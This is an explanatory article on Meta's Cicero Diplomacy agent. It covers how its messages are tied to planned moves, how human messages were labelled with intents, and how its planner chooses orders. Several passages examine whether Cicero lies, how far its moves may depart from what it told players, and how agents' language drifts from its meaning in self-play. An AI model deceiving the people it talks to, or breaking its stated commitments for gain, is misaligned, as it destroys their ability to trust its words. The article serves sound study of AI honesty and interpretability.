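# Cicero's intent-grounded dialogue in Diplomacy: how closely its messages followed its plans, and whether the design generalizes

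## Diplomacy, Cicero and the idea of a readable plan

Cicero is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players spend much of their time talking each other into and out of alliances. Meta built it and, in a November announcement, called it the first AI to reach human-level performance in the game (Meta, 2022). Cicero sent messages in ordinary English to human players, who gave no sign during play of suspecting that it was a machine.

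Before Cicero sent a message, a planning program chose a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. A language model then wrote a message to go with those moves, which the team called the intent. The intent was a few lines of text in the game's own notation, so anyone who knows the game can read it and compare the message with the plan behind it. This comparison usually isn't possible with an agent that talks.

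### A game of unenforceable promises

Each of the seven players runs a European great power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Centers also determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong. In the spring and fall of each game year, the players talk privately in pairs, then secretly write orders for all their units, and all the orders take effect at once.

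*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced Cicero, includes a short exchange that shows what players discuss. England asks whether France would like the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium, which would help the army hold its ground. France declines because the army is moving to Holland. England agrees to support that move instead.

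Suppose a German army is in Holland. If a French army attacks alone from Belgium, the result is a standoff because the two sides have equal strength. If the English fleet in the North Sea supports the attack, France has a strength of two against one and takes Holland, which is a supply center. In the game's notation, France orders "BEL - HOL" and England orders "NTH S BEL - HOL", which means the North Sea fleet supports the move from Belgium to Holland.

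France can't force England to support its attack on Holland, and it has little chance of taking Holland without that support. England can order its fleet to do something else, or warn Germany about the attack, and France will find out when everyone else does. Most of the game's conversation is about arrangements like this, promises about later turns, and who can be trusted.

### A planner, a dialogue model and filters

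The planner, one of Cicero's three main parts, first predicted what people would do in each seat, given the board and the conversations so far. It then searched for stronger moves that didn't stray too far from that prediction. This produced one set of orders that Cicero meant to play and another that it would propose to the player it was writing to. Those orders, plus a rough continuation into the next turn, made up the intent.

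The dialogue model turned the intent into English. It was a neural network with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on internet text and then on some 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. Those messages came without intents attached, so the team used another model to infer the intents. The dialogue model based each new message on the board, the conversation and the intent. In Meta's example, Cicero plays France and its plan has England supporting it into Burgundy. The resulting message might greet England and ask whether it is willing to do so this turn.

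Finally, filters removed candidate messages that were nonsense, contradicted the intent, or would hurt Cicero's position.

The planner ran again each time Cicero sent or received a message, and the intent could change. When the negotiation period ended, Cicero played its moves from the most recent intent.

The team entered Cicero in an online league of "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages. The organizers did not tell its opponents that one player was a machine, and the opponents learned this only after the research was over. If nobody had won by the end of the game year 1908, play stopped and the players split the points in proportion to the square of the number of centers each held, so twelve centers earned four times as much as six. An equal share for seven players is 14.3%. Cicero averaged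 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%.

Cicero placed 10th of 83. That rank slightly understates its performance, because six of the nine people above it had played only one game each. Of the 19 participants who played at least five games, only one did better.

How much the intents contributed to this is harder to tell. The team never put a version without them in front of people. One member explained through MetaAI_Official, the account the team used for a question session on Reddit, that such an agent would probably have frustrated its partners and given itself away. In simulation the intents did not help the score at all. Playing alone against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero averaged 32.0%, and a version with neither intents nor filters averaged 35.5%. Bakhtin and colleagues put this down to a weakness of the imitation agents, which became friendlier the more messages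 they received, more or less regardless of content. Without filters, more messages got through. That is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves the case for intents resting on the quality of the messages and not on the number of games won. (*More Victories* is also the first half of the title of a later independent assessment, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which disputes how far Cicero had mastered communication.)

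### What happens to language in self-play

Programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker learned largely by playing against copies of themselves. This works in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because certain self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, where a player needs allies, because a copy of the player shares all its habits and so is a very unusual ally. Even in Diplomacy without talking, an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did badly when playing with several people, having never learned what they expected of an ally.

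The trouble gets worse when agents use language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), agents bargained over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practiced bargaining through reinforcement learning, which strengthened whatever earned them more points. When the researchers updated both agents this way, the agents' language drifted away from human language. So the researchers froze one agent and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement.

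Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) takes its title from one of the drifted agents' offers and reprints more of the conversation from The Atlantic. More importantly, the lab told the magazine that such exchanges sometimes still ended in successful deals. The reward was based on points in the final deal, not on whether the agents used English.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied a less obvious form of the same failure, which they call semantic drift. Every message is still a good English phrase, but agents come to use messages in ways that are inconsistent with what the words mean. In their smallest example, an instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both get a reward if the button is red for a triangle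 or blue for a square.

Let *a* be the probability that the instructor sends the message whose English meaning is correct, and *b* the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. The pair succeeds if both follow English or if both reverse it, so their chance of success is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

There are two perfect solutions. One is *a* = *b* = 1, which is English. The other is *a* = *b* = 0, a reversed code in which "push red" reliably gets the blue button pushed, and it receives the same reward. Training raises *a* when *b* is above one half and lowers it when *b* is below, and *a* affects *b* in the same way. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever *a* + *b* starts below 1, the pair ends at the reversed code. For example, an executor that starts out following English 70% of the time will still unlearn it if its instructor starts out using English 20% of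 the time.

Their remedy was to make one executor serve several instructors with different tasks. In the toy game, this removes the drift if the executor starts above one half and the instructors start alike. It also reduced the drift in a real-time strategy game.

Cicero's team, which included both Jacob and Lewis, did something blunter: no reward ever trained the dialogue model. It only learned to predict what human players had written. Reinforcement learning went into the planner's estimates of which positions are good, with a penalty for departing from human behavior. (The value of a message for winning did enter at the filters, but those could only choose among finished messages.)

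Imitating people keeps the dialogue model's English readable but doesn't connect it to Cicero's plan, since what a person might plausibly write on this board may have nothing to do with the moves Cicero is about to make. The model also has to learn from chat logs which moves are legal and which are good. Making the intent an input dealt with both problems. The planner handled the strategy, and the dialogue model had a definite set of legal moves to write about.

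### Interpretable by design, and for whom

An agent is interpretable by design if its builders gave it an internal variable that people can read and that helps cause its output. More commonly, researchers train a network first and try to interpret it afterwards. In probing, for instance, a researcher records the activity inside a trained network and fits a small second model to predict something from it, such as whether the agent is about to attack Holland. If the prediction works, the activity contains that information, but it takes further experiments to find out whether the network uses it.

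Cicero's intent is an explicit input to its dialogue model, so nobody has to search for it inside the network. Changing the intent while keeping the board and the conversation the same directly tests whether it affects the message. However, this test covers only the link between intent and message. The planner's judgments about who is winning and the wording of the messages both come from neural networks that are no easier to read than any other.

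A readable variable also has to keep its meaning, and the drift experiments show that it can lose it. Jacob and colleagues describe language as a promising "interpretable interface between planning and control", but with their reversed code the interface looks fine and a person reading it would be wrong every time. Part of Cicero's intent is well protected against this. The orders for Cicero's own units in its final intent are the orders it plays, and "BEL - HOL" moves an army from Belgium to Holland however any network interprets the string. The step from orders to words lacks this protection, because the dialogue model learned what an order implies for a message from labeled examples and could only be as reliable as the labels.

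Cicero's developers could read its plans. Andrew Goff, a team member whom Meta introduces as a three-time Diplomacy world champion, wrote through MetaAI_Official that you could see from Cicero's internals that it meant its messages when it sent them, even if it changed its plan later. Whether that clears it of lying is disputed. Anyone else with logs of the intents could check the same thing. *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to the released code, offers game data and visualizations, limited to conversations with players who consented, but does not mention intents among them. The model weights are also public, so an outsider with enough hardware can run Cicero and record new intents.

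An overseer could read Cicero's plan, but the other players saw only its messages and, a few minutes later, its moves. The design depended on this secrecy, since an enemy who could read the intent would know where Cicero planned to attack. Cicero's filters estimated a message's value on the assumption that the recipient did not know its planned orders.

A reader who has Cicero's plan can ask whether the message matches the intent, whether the move matches the message, and whether the intent explains why Cicero sent the message at all.

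Bakhtin and colleagues print a training example, with invented dialogue, in which a message's request matches the intent but its stated reason can't be checked against it. Turkey's orders in the intent send its fleet from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea, and Austria's have a fleet in Greece support that move. Turkey's message asks Austria for support into the Ionian and adds that Turkey can't have Italy in the Aegean. The request matches the intent, but the eventual move might not match the message. In a live game the planner would run again after every message, so a promise that fitted the plan when Cicero made it might not fit the orders it played. The intent contains orders for Turkey and Austria and nothing about Italy, so a reader who had the whole plan would still have to guess whether the worry about Italy had anything to do with the request or was just the kind of thing people write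 when they want support.

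## How human messages were labelled with intents

The webDiplomacy logs contain players' messages and the orders they finally submitted, but not what a player intended when writing each message. A separate intent annotation model therefore predicted orders that would fit each message, and the dialogue model trained on those predictions as if they were the writer's plan. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), describes these labels as "corresponding planned moves", but strictly speaking they are guesses about what the writer planned.

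Cicero's intent labels applied an older technique. Researchers use a program to extract a property of finished text, such as its style, and attach it to every training example. The model learns to predict the text given this property, called a control code, and researchers can then set the code to steer what the model writes. Cicero's control code was a set of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the amount of control depends on how closely the labels match the messages. If the two were often unrelated, the model would learn to ignore the labels.

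### What the intent of a message is

Bakhtin and colleagues define intent through prediction. A message has intent *z* if *z* is the most likely set of actions that the sender and the recipient will take, on the current turn and several future ones, if no further dialogue follows the message. (In practice the labels ran through the next movement turn.) For a message *y* written in situation *x*, which includes the board and the conversation so far, this amounts to

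*z* = the *a* that maximizes *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*, no further dialogue),

where *a* ranges over the possible orders for the two players.

The team wanted to control what a message is meant to achieve. This definition approximates that by the message's likely effect on the two players' orders, without referring to the writer's state of mind. The intent therefore includes the recipient's orders. When England asks France for support and France is likely to give it, the support is part of the intent. Every message has an intent, even "good luck everyone", because the players will order something whatever they talk about.

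The definition suits honest messages better than lies. Suppose Germany promises France to stay out of Burgundy but plans to attack it. If nobody writes anything more, Germany will most likely attack, so the definition, read literally, makes the attack the intent of the promise. The team instead wanted the labels to be orders that "closely reflect the content" of the message, so the labeling procedure tends to favor what a message proposes, even when a lying sender would do something different.

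### Why the orders actually played are poor labels

The simplest way to label a message would be to copy the orders that its sender and recipient submitted at the end of the turn, but this can mislabel messages sent before the players agreed on a plan. England and France ended their exchange about the army in Belgium by agreeing on the move to Holland, so even their earlier messages would be labelled with the orders "NTH S BEL - HOL" for England and "BEL - HOL" for France.

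Those orders fit England's last message, but copying them onto its opening question pairs an offer to help an army stay where it is with an order that helps it leave. England hadn't yet heard about Holland when it asked the question. The label that fits the question is one neither player ordered, "NTH S BEL" for England and "BEL H" for France, meaning that the army in Belgium holds its position with the fleet's support.

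Nobody lied in that exchange, because the plan changed as they talked. A plan can also change after a firm promise. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people playing against Cicero marked each message they sent as true or a lie. When Germany asked to keep Burgundy clear, the person playing France replied "Yes, we can do that", marked the reply as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Someone playing England wrote that they were holding London, marked the message as true, and then moved the army from London to Edinburgh. The study's explanation is that people are sometimes honest when they write and later decide to break their word.

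People do sometimes lie. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), ran twelve games in which a bot forwarded a message only after its sender had marked it as truthful or deceptive. The players sent 17,289 messages and marked 842 of them, close to 5%, as lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, in *Should I Trust You?* (2025), later sorted these lies by type and found that 286, under 1.7% of all messages, were about moves. In one, Russia tells Turkey that it will move its army from Ukraine to Galicia and asks for support. The other lies included false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information, which matter less here because the labels consist only of orders.

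A labeling method has to handle both lies and changed plans, but changed plans probably make more labels wrong, since most negotiations include a few proposals that are never carried out.

### Removing the turns that looked dishonest

The intent annotation model began as BART-large, a general-purpose language model. The team trained it first to predict Diplomacy messages, and then to predict the orders that players submitted at the end of the turn. It took as input the conversation, the board, earlier orders and some details about the game and the player's rating, and it produced orders in the game's notation. For example, "A VEN H; F ION TUN" orders an Italian army to hold in Venice and a fleet to move from the Ionian Sea to Tunis.

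A model trained this way on every game would also learn from the turns in which people said one thing and did another. The team had no record of which turns those were, so it used the fact that people complain when someone betrays them. A dialogue model that has seen enough of these complaints can estimate how likely one would be after any given turn. Bakhtin and colleagues turned this into a lie score:

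*L*(*s*ₜ, *D*ₜ) = max₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Σₘ *P*ᵢ→ⱼ(*m* | *s*ₜ₊₁, *D*ₜ).

Here *D*ₜ is the dialogue of turn *t*, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the situation at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see what happened. The sum runs over a list of messages *m* such as "you lied to me last turn", and *P*ᵢ→ⱼ is the probability that player *i* sends that message to player *j*. If the list had only two accusations, and the model gave France a 4% chance of sending England the first and a 2% chance of sending the second, the pair France and England would score 6%. The whole turn would also score 6% if no other pair of players scored higher. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

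The model that computed these probabilities was trained without intents, because its scores were a step in creating them. Its training data also had no messages labeled as lies, which is why the paper calls it a zero-shot lie detector.

The score doesn't distinguish lies from honest changes of mind, because the victim may send the same complaint after either. That doesn't matter for this purpose, since the player's messages and orders disagree in both cases. Lies that the victim would never notice are harder to detect with this method.

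The cut probably left many lies in place. The webDiplomacy games with dialogue average about 320 messages each. If their players lied about moves as often as those in the games of Peskov and colleagues, each game would contain about five such lies. A game that stops after 1908, like Cicero's league games, has 16 movement turns, so a 5% cut would remove less than one turn per game. This estimate is rough, and webDiplomacy players may lie less, since Peskov's team paid $10 to whoever told the most successful lies. Some leftover lies also do little harm. The annotation model outputs the orders to which it assigns the highest probability, and if most promises in its training data came true, the most likely orders after a promise are the promised ones.

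The team did not publish a direct measure of the lie score's accuracy. Catching lies as people tell them is hard. In Peskov and colleagues' study, recipients scored 22.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of lies that get caught. Wongkamjan and colleagues' best detector used Cicero's estimates of who is winning to compute how attractive an offer looked to the recipient, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and what the sender stood to gain. On 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, but it found only 24% of the lies. A small Llama model flagged 45.5% of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

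Detecting lies was easier with Cicero's lie score because the score could use the next turn's board. It was also only needed to filter a training set, where discarding some honest turns does little harm.

### Labeling a message as if both players had agreed

After training the annotation model, the team ran it on each message with an altered version of the conversation. They first cut everything after that message, so the input for England's opening question contained nothing about Holland.

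That leaves the question unanswered, and a model that predicts what people do next may well predict that the players won't act on it. So the team added two invented messages at the end, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." These made it look as if the players had agreed to whatever the original message proposed. The label for England's question was then support for an army holding in Belgium.

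The model's input also depended on whose orders it was predicting. For the sender's orders, the input included every message the sender had sent or received up to that point. For the recipient's, it included only the messages between the two players, to suggest that the recipient was coordinating with nobody else. If France had privately promised Germany to leave Holland alone, the prediction of France's orders for a message from England would not take that promise into account. The recipient's half of a label is therefore closer to what the recipient would do if it were talking only to the sender than to a forecast of its actual orders.

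The supplement describes the 5% cut as a step in training the annotation model, although some accounts of Cicero say the dialogue model learned only from truthful players. The annotation model then labeled every message in the training data, including the lies. When a player falsely promises to stay out of Burgundy, the label should ideally contain orders that keep the promise, so that the dialogue model sees the two together. Labels copied from the orders actually played would have taught it that a promise not to attack Burgundy sometimes goes with an attack. Noam Brown, one of the team's leaders, wrote through MetaAI_Official that the dialogue model is trained to write messages that "honestly correspond" to its intents. This labeling is much of the reason they do.

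The labelling method may not have worked for every lie. Suppose Germany tells France that Burgundy is safe just after agreeing with Italy to attack it. The annotation model predicts Germany's orders from both conversations. The invented agreement with France favors a label that matches the promise, but the plan with Italy favors one that shows the attack, so the label could be either.

During play, Cicero's planner supplied the intents, and the agent used neither the annotation model nor the lie score. Another team member, Jonathan Gray, confirmed that the final agent did not explicitly try to detect deception.

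### The test on 194 messages

To check the labels, members of the team annotated 194 messages by hand with the orders each one reflected. For example, they annotated "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with "A MUN - BUR". They then counted how often the model's prediction contained those orders. Each row below adds one step to the row above it, and the last column converts Bakhtin and colleagues' percentages into approximate message counts.

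| Annotation model | Predictions containing the hand-labeled orders | Messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77% | 45 |
| Started from a dialogue model | 87% | 25 |
| With the invented agreement messages | 93% | 14 |
| Trained only on the truthful subset | 97% | 6 |

The largest gain came from starting with a model already trained on Diplomacy players' messages. Removing suspicious turns helped least, although it more than halved the remaining errors. That last improvement was a difference of about eight messages, and with a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 93% to 99%, rather than exactly 97%.

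The people who wrote the answers had also built the model, and they reported the effect of each design choice on the same 194 messages. If they also used those results to decide which steps to keep, the final figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Who wrote the answers hardly matters for messages like the one about Munich, because anyone who knows the game would write the same order. It could matter more for vague messages.

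The scoring rule is a bigger limitation, because a prediction counts as correct if it contains the labeled orders, whatever else it contains. For the message about Munich, a prediction that moves that army to Burgundy counts as correct even if its orders for every other German unit are absurd.

Intents also contain many orders that the message isn't about. In the training example where Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea, the intent contains 20 orders, with nine for the current turn, one for a new army in the winter, and ten for the following spring. The message is about two of them. The other 18 include an Austrian army moving from Vienna to Galicia and a Turkish fleet moving from Ankara to the Black Sea, which the message doesn't mention.

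An intent is supposed to cover all of both players' units, so these extra orders aren't mistakes in themselves. They might be good predictions, but the test doesn't measure that. The 97% means that when a message clearly calls for an order, the label almost always includes it. Someone reading Cicero's intents to find out what a message is about would need the orders in the label to be likely to appear in the message, and the 97% doesn't show that.

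The figure also applies only to messages that reflect some order. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, annotators reviewed 8,878 utterances from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected and found no intended move in 4,412 of them, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Cicero's annotation model would still give a message like that a full set of orders, based on the board and the rest of the conversation. This follows from the definition, but the message contains nothing to check the label against.

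It's also unclear whether the 97% holds for the later part of an intent. The supplement describes the test first, then says the team trained models in the same way to predict orders through the next movement turn and used the result to label the data. The one test message it prints is about the current turn. Orders for the next turn are harder to predict because they depend on what happens in the current one. In the Turkish example, the spring orders send the fleet from the Aegean to the Ionian a second time, which makes sense only if the attack Turkey is asking Austria to support fails.

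### Richer intents that the team rejected

During development, Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would have specified more about a message, by naming a subset of the orders for it to focus on, including the actions of third parties, or setting a tone. They rejected these because richer intents are harder to annotate on human messages, harder for the planner to select, and more likely to take the language model outside what it saw in training.

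Every game record contains the orders for every unit, so the annotation model had plenty of complete orders to learn from. But the records don't show which of those orders a message was about, or whether its tone was warm, so somebody would have to go through messages and mark this by hand.

The annotators for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later did something similar, representing what each utterance said about the game as a graph of concepts such as "move", "ally" and "betray". This format, known as abstract meaning representation, captures only what the text expresses, and it can include third parties. Only 598 of the 8,878 utterances contained all the information needed. Another 3,306 left out something like the type, location or nationality of a unit, as in "just bumping Bulgaria from Romania", which doesn't specify whose unit is moving. A parser trained on these graphs scored 66.6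 out of 100 for overlap with the human versions. This gives some idea of how much harder the narrower kind of label is to produce, though it isn't comparable with Cicero's 97%, because the score also drops when a graph contains things it shouldn't.

The planner selects a set of orders by estimating how well each option is likely to turn out. It has no such estimate for friendly or cold messages, so the team would have needed another way to choose between them.

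The last concern was that each additional setting multiplies the number of possible intents, and many of them would match nothing that people had written. A cheerful message to Italy about Russia's fleet, sent while attacking Italy, might have few precedents even in 12.9 million messages, and a language model is less reliable when its input looks unlike its training data. The annotation model could at least attach complete orders for two players to every message. But Turkey's label didn't single out the two orders about the Ionian Sea, so the dialogue model had to learn which of the 20 orders a player would bring up.

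## How the planner chooses an intent

When Cicero is about to write to another player, there is no message to label yet, so the intent must come from the planner. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the settings for each step of the planner's calculation, in enough detail to calculate how much weight Cicero gave to staying consistent with what it had told people.

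### Thirty-five candidates per player

An action here is a complete set of orders, one for each of a player's units. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with seven units has roughly eight billion possible actions, which the planner cuts to 35.

The planner starts with the anchor policy, a language model that predicts what orders people would give, based on the board, the recent orders and the conversations. The team trained it much like the intent annotation model, first on players' messages and then on their orders, but it predicts all seven players' orders from one player's point of view. If Cicero is England, the model predicts Austria's orders without seeing what Austria and Italy have written to each other.

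The planner samples 30 actions for each player from the anchor policy. Sampling this way is slow and, on its own, would miss strong moves that people rarely play. So the planner also draws up to 1,024 actions from a faster network and keeps the 30 to which that network gives the highest probability. This network was trained through self-play and doesn't take the dialogue as input. The anchor policy then scores all 60 actions, and the planner keeps the 35 with the highest scores. At most 30 of these can come from the anchor policy's samples, so at least five come from the self-play network.

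For the rest of the cycle, these 35 actions and their relative probabilities stand in for the anchor policy.

### Predicting a player with piKL

The anchor policy only imitates people, so it copies their mistakes and is easy to mislead. piKL corrects it by assuming that each player wants a high score but also tends to do what people usually do in that situation. Player *i* is assumed to maximize

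*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, which gives each action a probability, and π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies. The expected score is *u*ᵢ, and τᵢ is the anchor policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) log(πᵢ(*a*)/τᵢ(*a*)), measures how far the player's policy is from the anchor and is zero when the two are identical. The anchor strength λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

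What a player should do depends on what the others do, so piKL works in rounds. In round *t* it computes, for every action *a*,

πᵢ^Δt(*a*) ∝ τᵢ(*a*) exp(*Q*ᵢ^(t−1)(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*ᵢ^(t−1)(*a*) is the expected score of the action against the predictions so far, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one. It then averages this into the running prediction:

πᵗ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/*t*) π^Δt.

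Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England has promised to support its attack on Holland. Given their conversation, the anchor policy gives an 80% chance that England will help and a 20% chance that it will attack France instead. England's expected score is 0.10 if it helps and 0.13 if it attacks. (A solo win scores 1, and an equal split among the seven players gives each 0.143.) To keep the example simple, England's two expected scores stay fixed from round to round.

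At an anchor strength of 0.01, helping gets a weight of 0.8 × *e*¹⁰ and attacking gets 0.2 × *e*¹³. Dividing both by *e*¹⁰ leaves 0.8 and 4.02, so piKL predicts an attack with probability 4.02/4.82, or about 83%. At an anchor strength of 0.1, the scaled weights are 0.8 and 0.27, and the probability of an attack falls to about 25%.

Brown and colleagues also give a simpler reading of λ, as the extra expected score that multiplies the odds of an action by *e*, or about 2.7. With λ at 0.01, England's gain of 0.03 multiplies the odds by 2.7 three times, turning odds of 1 to 4 into 5 to 1.

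The prediction is that England will attack 83% of the time because that rate maximizes its utility, which is its expected score minus a penalty for departing from the anchor policy. At 83%, the expected score is 0.125 and the penalty is 0.009, leaving 0.116. Always attacking would raise the expected score to 0.130 but the penalty to 0.016, leaving 0.114. Following the anchor policy would carry no penalty, but the expected score would be only 0.106.

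*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL and tested it on Diplomacy without messages. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation against six imitation agents. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no anchor and predicted people's orders about 6% better.

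The Cicero supplement cites Jacob, Wu and colleagues for the claim that piKL models strong human players better than imitation does in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Their result for Diplomacy is weaker than that claim. piKL was clearly more accurate than imitation in chess and Go, but in Diplomacy it was equally accurate and played better. The Diplomacy result still makes piKL useful to a planner, but it isn't evidence that piKL predicts human players better than the anchor policy does.

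### Six kinds of opponent

The answer for England changed from 83% to 25% depending on λ, and nobody knows the right λ for an unfamiliar online player. Cicero therefore used a variant called DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), which draws a new λ for each player in every round from six values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3.

Each value represents a type of player. A player at 0.3 does roughly what people usually do after such a conversation, while a player at 0.001 does whatever benefits it most. In the example, the predicted chance that England attacks is almost 100% at the lowest value, 22% at the highest, and about 62% on average across all six. Cicero distrusts England's promise only because England would benefit from breaking it.

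The team adjusted the six anchor strengths to the position. It raised them when expected scores varied a lot from one simulated continuation to another, because people had seemed less sensitive to small differences in value in such positions. An increase in the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.10, for example, would roughly double the anchor strengths. The team also multiplied them by ten on the first turn, so that Cicero would predict and play the variety of openings that people do.

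The best test of this idea comes from Diplodocus, the team's agent for Diplomacy without talking. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with one bot and six people in every game. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%. An agent trained to exploit pure imitators averaged 23%, and one that had learned without human data averaged 13%. These averages are uncertain by about four points, so they don't clearly show that Diplodocus was better than the agent at 23%. The gap was much clearer in games among bots, where Diplodocus averaged 28–29% and that agent averaged 18%.

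### One conversation at a time

Diplodocus ran this calculation for all seven players at once, which is a problem when players talk privately. If Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria that it is moving to Venice, a calculation in which every player adjusts to all the others would let France react to a plan it has never heard of.

Cicero instead runs the calculation separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds per player. In each round, the planner draws an action for Cicero and one for the other player, and the self-play network fills in orders for the remaining five. The planner then works out the resulting board and uses a value network to estimate the two players' final scores. A full set of predictions takes 1,536 simulated turns.

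Each pairing also produces a prediction for Cicero, which represents what the other player might expect it to do. Cicero chooses its actual move separately, after combining the predictions for the other six players.

Combining the separate predictions for each country takes some care, because the other players have been talking too. For example, Germany may have agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't see which they chose, but it should expect France's move and Germany's support to match. The separate predictions lose this information. If each country is equally likely to pick either place, the move and the support match only half the time.

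The planner restores the match by sampling 1,000 combinations of the six players' actions and giving each combination *a* the weight

*w*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) / Πⱼ *P*(*a*ⱼ),

where *P* is the self-play network's probability. The top is the probability of the whole combination, and the bottom is what it would be if the players acted independently. Suppose the network gives 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each mismatch. Independent choices would give every combination 25%, so matches get a weight of 1.8 and mismatches 0.2. After reweighting, France and Germany coordinate 90% of the time.

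### Where the values come from

Everything described so far depends on the value network's estimates. The team trained this network through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behavior. Human games alone provided only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is weak evidence about a position many turns earlier.

Simulating conversations in all those games would have cost too much, so the self-play had no dialogue. The team's way around this was a further variant, CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared"). It replaces the separate anchor policies with a single one for the joint action of all seven players:

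π^Δt(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ^(t−1)(*a*ᵢ)/λ).

In human games, a German support order and the French move it supports tend to occur together because the players have discussed them. A model of joint actions learns this pattern without any messages as input. Seven players with 35 possible actions each have over ten billion combinations, so the team trained with an approximation that needed less compute, at λ = 0.03.

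The resulting values are based on the assumption that players coordinate in private. In tests against six agents that did coordinate, an agent using these values scored 55%, compared with 47% for one using values trained without this assumption. Against agents that acted independently, the scores were 22% and 26%, respectively. The first case matters more for Cicero. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero's average score fell from 32.0% to 25.8% when the team replaced these values with ones learned from human games alone.

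### How Cicero picks its own move

From its candidates, Cicero chooses the action *a* that maximizes

*u*ᵢ(*a*, π₋ᵢ) + 0.003 log τᵢ(*a*).

The planner chooses the action with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the action's expected score against the combined prediction of the other players' actions. The second is higher for actions that are more likely under the anchor policy, given the conversations. The chosen action is the one to which piKL would give the highest probability at an anchor strength of 0.003.

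The choice is less strictly tied to Cicero's dialogue than Bakhtin and colleagues make it sound when they describe it as the best response to the other players that is still "as consistent as possible with its dialogue". Suppose one action fits what Cicero has told people and another has an expected score 0.01 higher. Cicero chooses the consistent action only if its anchor probability is more than about 28 times the other's, because 0.003 times the natural logarithm of that ratio must exceed 0.01.

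| Extra expected score from the other action | How many times likelier the consistent action must be |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.003 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 28 |
| 0.02 | about 790 |

A difference of 0.01 in expected score is small. If a game ends with the centers split 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the player with six scores 0.18. Taking one more center from the player with five would raise that to 0.24, a gain of 0.06. So Cicero would drop a consistent action for a gain worth about a sixth of a center, unless the anchor policy strongly favored that action.

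The anchor policy sometimes does strongly favor one action. If Cicero has just agreed on a detailed plan, the policy might give 85% to the agreed orders and 3% to an alternative, a ratio of about 28. The second term, which rewards consistency, then outweighs a difference in expected value of up to about 0.01. After a vaguer conversation, the probabilities are spread over many actions, and this term does little more than break ties.

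The anchor policy also chose the 35 candidates, so the list may omit an excellent move that people would almost never make after such a conversation. This limits Cicero more firmly than the 0.003 does, but only for very unusual moves.

Neither limit quite measures whether Cicero keeps its word. The anchor policy predicts what people would do in Cicero's place, including breaking promises. If players in that position often attack an ally they have just reassured, the attack gets a high anchor probability. The value network takes the board and recent orders as input but none of the dialogue, so it can't lower a move's value for breaking a promise.

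The team deliberately chose a small λ for Cicero's own move. It wanted the dialogue to influence Cicero's predictions of other players more than its choice of orders, so that Cicero could deviate when the most humanlike move was a poor one. Compared with Diplodocus, which usually played at a much smaller λ of 0.0001, Cicero stayed fairly close to its anchor policy.

### Putting the intent together

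Cicero's half of the intent for the current turn is the action it has just chosen. The planner could have produced a range of possible actions, as it does for the other players, but the team wanted a single one so that Cicero would talk about the orders it meant to play. But when Cicero is about to attack the person it is writing to, the message may reveal the attack, a risk that a later filter tries to reduce. The dialogue model also has few examples of such messages to learn from, because players seldom announce these attacks honestly.

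The recipient's half takes more work. It has to be something the recipient might really do, something a person might bring up at this point in the conversation, and good for Cicero. For the second requirement the planner uses an imitation intent model, which the team trained on the labeled human messages to predict the intent of the next message. (The planner also adds one of this model's suggestions to the candidates for both players before it starts.)

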